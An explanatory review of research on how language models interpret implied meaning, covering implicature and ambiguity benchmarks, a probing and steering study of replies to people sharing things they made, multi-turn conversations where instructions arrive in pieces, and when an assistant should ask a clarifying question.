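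In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (2026), language models chose a speaker's intended meaning more accurately when a system used them to explain the speaker's words by Grice's principles than when they answered in a single pass.

### Tests of implied meaning

Ruis and colleagues tested models on 600 exchanges in which the reply implies yes or no. In one, Esther asks "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan replies "I have to work". The researchers added either "which means no" or "which means yes", and counted a model as right if it gave the correct version a higher probability. People averaged 86.2%. Most models that hadn't been trained to follow varied instructions scored much closer to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 got about 82%, and 86.5% when its prompt included examples of step-by-step reasoning.

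Replies that depend on context were often harder for both models and people. "Some" nearly always implies "not all", but "I've gotta get up early" means no only in certain conversations, such as after an invitation to stay for a drink. The test didn't put the same reply after different questions, so it can't show whether a model would have changed its answer when the context changed.

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies ambiguity through what a sentence implies. "All the taxis didn't arrive" implies "No taxi arrived" on one reading but not on the other. The paper's AmbiEnt dataset has 1,645 examples annotated by linguists. People judged the readings GPT-4 wrote to be correct only 32% of the time, compared with 90% for those in the dataset.

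Newer models still have trouble with implied meaning in real conversations. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) tested models on 271 implicatures and on remarks that cancel them. If Bo offers to help and Aya says "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks", she implies that Bo could buy them. If she adds that Cai must have done it by now, Bo should drop that conclusion, although her first sentence hasn't changed. The table gives accuracy in percent.

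| | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Short written exchanges, implied meaning | 91 | 81 (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| Short written exchanges, implied meaning and its cancellation | 90 | 76 (Qwen 3 32B Thinking) |
| Real phone conversations, implied meaning | 78 | 60 (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Real phone conversations, implied meaning and its cancellation | 72 | 40 (Qwen 3 32B Thinking) |

The human and model scores aren't strictly comparable. A model is right if it rates the implied meaning as more likely than not. People are right if their ratings are above their own average, which is an easier standard because half of the items they rated included a cancellation. There were also only 50 phone conversations.

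Models did as well as people on sentences with "some", but background knowledge may explain this. Two models got all of these items right without seeing the sentence or its context. They had apparently learned that "not all" is usually a safe answer.

After an irrelevant remark, GPT-5.4 kept its interpretation of 96% of the phone conversations. After a remark that should have strengthened or cancelled the implied meaning, it updated correctly on only 32%. The scoring explains part of this difference. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues estimated GPT-5.4's probabilities from ten answers per item. If the model accepted the implied meaning in all ten before a strengthening remark, the remark couldn't raise the probability, and the model failed the item. A cancellation counted only if the model had first recognised the implied meaning, which it did in fewer than half of the phone conversations.

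### One question in several contexts

*DRInQ* tests whether models can tell what the same question implies in different contexts. GPT-4o wrote several contexts for each of 300 everyday questions, along with what the speaker implies in each one. The tested model sees the question in one context and chooses from five interpretations. The four wrong options are the question's usual meaning and its meanings in other contexts, so the wording alone gives little help.

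On 400 hard items, OpenAI's o3 scored highest of 12 models, at 67%, while people averaged 88%. The way Arai and Ren chose the items probably exaggerates this gap. They picked many of the 400 because models had disagreed with people on them, and GPT-4o got about 82% on the full set. They also kept only items on which at least four of five annotators agreed, so the human score can't be below 80% if it comes from the same annotators.

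Still, the models often make mistakes by reading too much into one detail. In one context, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

GPT-5 Nano's accuracy on the full set rose from 41% to as much as 73% when prompts warned against such mistakes or led it through the question, the context and the speaker's intent. These prompts made little difference to larger models. In a separate study, *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), people rated replies higher when the prompt had drawn the model's attention to implied meaning.

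### Praise or criticism for the same birdhouse

A model that chooses the right interpretation from a list may still give an unsuitable reply. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) tested how models reply to people who share something they have made. The messages end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now," but begin with different sentences that show what the sender wants. A sender who says they rarely share things but are proud of this one wants recognition, while a sender who asks the model to be blunt about any flaws wants criticism.

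Kwon wrote eight openings of each kind and combined them with 60 objects. In the first experiment, Kwon recorded a model's internal activations just before it started to reply, and trained a simple classifier to predict from them which of the two the sender wanted.

Such a classifier could succeed by relying on particular words, such as "flaws" if it appeared in every request for criticism. Kwon therefore trained the classifier on seven pairs of openings, tested it on the eighth, and repeated this for each pair. A second classifier, given only the words of the message, got 48% on the unfamiliar openings, about the same as guessing. The classifier using the activations of Qwen2.5-3B got 74% at an early layer and 100% at a later one. It also reached 100% on the other five main models.

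The control rules out shared words but not a shared theme. Word counts don't link "flaws" with "blunt", but a language model's activations easily can. Kwon tested other versions. When both kinds of opening explicitly requested celebration or criticism, the classifier still scored 90% to 100% on four models. When the sender stated no wish and mentioned only that the object was a present for their mother or was going in a portfolio, it scored 87% to 95%. Counting words worked better in these versions, at 69% and 65%, so they control for shared words less well than the main test.

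The models' replies often didn't fit what the sender wanted. For the 60 messages asking for recognition, the table shows the percentage of replies that made no unrequested offer of feedback or help.

| Model | By default | 95% interval | With adjusted activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 45–68 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 47–72 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65 | 53–77 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82 | 72–92 | 90 |
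| Mistral-7B | 88 | 80–95 | 92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93 | 87–98 | 96 |

Kwon concludes that all six models represent the sender's intent, but that three of them often fail to act on it. These three did respond somewhat to the context, offering feedback in about 35% to 43% of replies when the sender wanted recognition and in well over half when the sender wanted criticism.

A classifier can show that activations contain information about the intent, but not that the model uses this information. To test whether it does, Kwon pushed the activations, while the model was writing, in the direction that the classifier associates with wanting recognition. Unrequested feedback became much rarer, as the last column shows. Kwon argues that this direction differs from the one for a general tendency to offer feedback, because the two are nearly at right angles. But the same push also reduced feedback for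 senders who had asked for it, from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% in another.

An ordinary instruction that explained what the sender wanted worked almost as well, raising Qwen2.5-3B's score from 65% to 93%. A vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%.

The results for replies depend mainly on one contrast, recognition against criticism. A second contrast, between wanting to vent and wanting a solution, gave similar results on Qwen2.5-3B, but Llama-3.1-8B already did well on it. On a third contrast, between wanting support and wanting help, the classifier scored only 71% to 86%, and adjusting the activations had no more effect than random changes of the same size. All the models are open and date from 2023 to 2024, and the six in the table have at most 14 billion parameters. Kwon scored only the first 40 tokens (about 30 words) of each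 reply, so later advice didn't count.

Kwon designed the study alone, wrote the messages and was one of three people who checked the automatic scoring on 60 replies. The raters didn't know which replies came from adjusted models, and the other two agreed with Kwon about as well as with each other, so Kwon's ratings are unlikely to have distorted the results. The choice of messages matters more, because the model never sees the birdhouse and can hardly criticise it, and some proud makers might not mind an offer of feedback. Kwon accepts that withholding feedback isn't always the best response.

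### Who decides what the speaker meant

Kwon decided what each sender wanted before writing the message, so every item has a known intent, but readers may not see it. Arai and Ren checked whether the annotators' consensus matched the meaning that GPT-4o had written each context to convey. It did 81% of the time in an ordinary sample, but only 27% of the time on the hard items. Arai and Ren scored models against the consensus, so a model that always recovered the intended meaning would have scored 27% on the hard items.

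If meaning depends on intention, as Grice held, the speaker seems the best person to ask, but this is usually impossible with existing recordings. The phone conversations in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* come from a collection published in 1992, and strangers judged them from transcripts.

Speakers can also fail to make themselves clear. Arai and Ren asked people to invent a situation in which "Are we having dinner at home tonight?" is an insult. One person described a husband asking his wife this after a failed home-cooked meal. The writer meant the question as criticism of her cooking, but Arai and Ren note that the husband could just as well be consoling her. A model that chose the kinder reading wouldn't have missed anything in the text.

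Whose interpretation should count as correct depends on what the test is for. If it tests how ordinary readers would take a remark, annotators are the right judges, as long as they resemble the people who will use the model. Arai and Ren warn that their annotators' judgements reflect English-speaking norms. For an assistant that acts on a user's behalf, what the user wanted matters more. A fair test of this should include only items where the user can confirm the intent and most readers can work it out from the text.

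### Disagreement and real ambiguity

When annotators disagree, one of them may have been careless, or the text may support both readings. Ruis and colleagues found both causes among the human errors in their test. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues say their five ratings per item are too few to distinguish carelessness from ambiguity.

Requiring four out of five annotators to agree doesn't remove all the ambiguous items. Suppose readers are evenly split between two meanings. Five random readers will split 5–0 or 4–1 in 12 of the 32 possible outcomes, so the item passes 37.5% of the time, with a "correct" answer that depends on which readers were picked. With 20 readers and the same 80% rule, it would pass about 1% of the time. Asking annotators to explain their choices also helps, since a careless reader is less likely to have a good reason.

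Filtering can also remove useful items. Ruis and colleagues criticise an earlier test for leaving out items that its makers found ambiguous, because interpreting unclear language is part of what such a test should measure. A tester can instead keep these items and record every reasonable reading, as AmbiEnt does. The tester can then credit a model for listing the readings, giving each a probability close to the share of people who chose it, or asking which one the speaker meant.

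### Requests that arrive in pieces

Many requests are unclear at first only because the user hasn't finished explaining. For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and Zhou (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. One conversation starts with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

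Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower when the model received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when it received the whole instruction at once. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models kept 95.1% of their original performance when the researchers listed all the pieces in one message. Performance fell even though the scoring favoured the longer conversations, where a model could try several answers and any correct one counted.

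The models' consistency declined more than their ability. The researchers ran each conversation ten times. Scores near the top of the ten runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to answer too early, guess missing details, and rely on their earlier answers.

A further experiment shows the effect of those earlier answers. GPT-4o scored 90.9% with all the pieces in one message and 59.1% with the pieces spread over several turns. When the user repeated all the pieces in a final message, the model scored 76.6%. That message contained everything the model needed, so the remaining gap of about 14 points must come from the conversation before it.

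The simulated user is a simplification, since few people reveal a task one fact at a time. But performance also fell when the researchers split an instruction into only two pieces. They checked several hundred conversations and found that errors in the simulation put the model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2% of them.

Newer models have the same problem. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted 414 of these tasks for eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. They also had users ask about a change, such as buying two bags instead of four, and then accept or reject it. The proposal is the same in both cases, but only acceptance changes the correct answer.

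| How the model received the task | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| In one message | 91.7 |
| Over several turns | 55.4 |
| Over several turns, with two extra questions that change nothing | 51.0 |
| Over several turns, with a change that the user accepts | 49.9 |
| Over several turns, with a change that the user rejects | 47.4 |

Of the new mistakes after a rejected change, 59.6% contained the rejected detail. The drop in accuracy varied greatly between tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93% on programming, but from 94.4% to 43.0% on database queries. Five of the eight models got either 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks right over several turns, although they differ a lot in ability. This suggests that something in the way these conversations unfold limits all of them. Extra training raised one model's score from 42.1% to 64.5%, so models can solve more of these tasks in this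 form.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that models can do such tasks but fail to work out what the user wants. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, found that this is only part of the explanation. When they gave models the user's true final requirements, the models performed better, but still worse than with a single message.

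### When to ask

After the first message about Jay's snowballs, any number would be a guess, so the best reply is to ask for the missing details. In other cases, whether to ask depends on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the probability of the most likely reading, C the cost of acting on the wrong one, and q the cost of bothering the user with a question. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is better when

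(1 − p) · C > q.

Suppose someone asks for a taxi at seven, and there is a 90% chance they mean the morning. If a wrong booking costs £40 and answering a question takes £1 worth of the user's time, guessing has an expected cost of £4, so the assistant should ask. If the user only wants a reminder, which is easy to reschedule, a mistake might cost £5. The expected cost of guessing is then 50p, so the assistant should go ahead without asking.

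*Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (2024) treats a request for clarification as the correct response to an ambiguous question. Its method has the model spell out the question more fully. If the model's uncertainty then drops enough, the method counts this as a sign that the original question was ambiguous to the model.

Models can also learn to wait. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small open models to hold back or ask when details were missing. After this stage, they tended to hold back too often. A second stage trained the models to answer at the end of a conversation as they would if they had received everything in one message. On mathematics problems revealed in pieces, they then reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message performance.

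A test that rewards clarifying questions also needs clear requests, or a model that always asks would get full marks. The tester can pair "Get me a taxi at seven" with "Get me a taxi at seven in the morning" and give credit for a question only after the first. Testers learn little from counting questions alone. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), where models could look up documents and users revealed details gradually, 40.7% of the models' turns were requests for clarification and 44.2% were attempts to answer. Some of those attempts came when the model already had all the details.

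Even a reasonable question can be unwelcome. Arai and Ren note that people are often indirect to be polite or save face. In one of their examples, a timid guest asks a host sitting by an open, draughty window, "Don't you feel cold?" If the host replies "Are you telling me to close the window?", the guest has to make the request they were trying to avoid.
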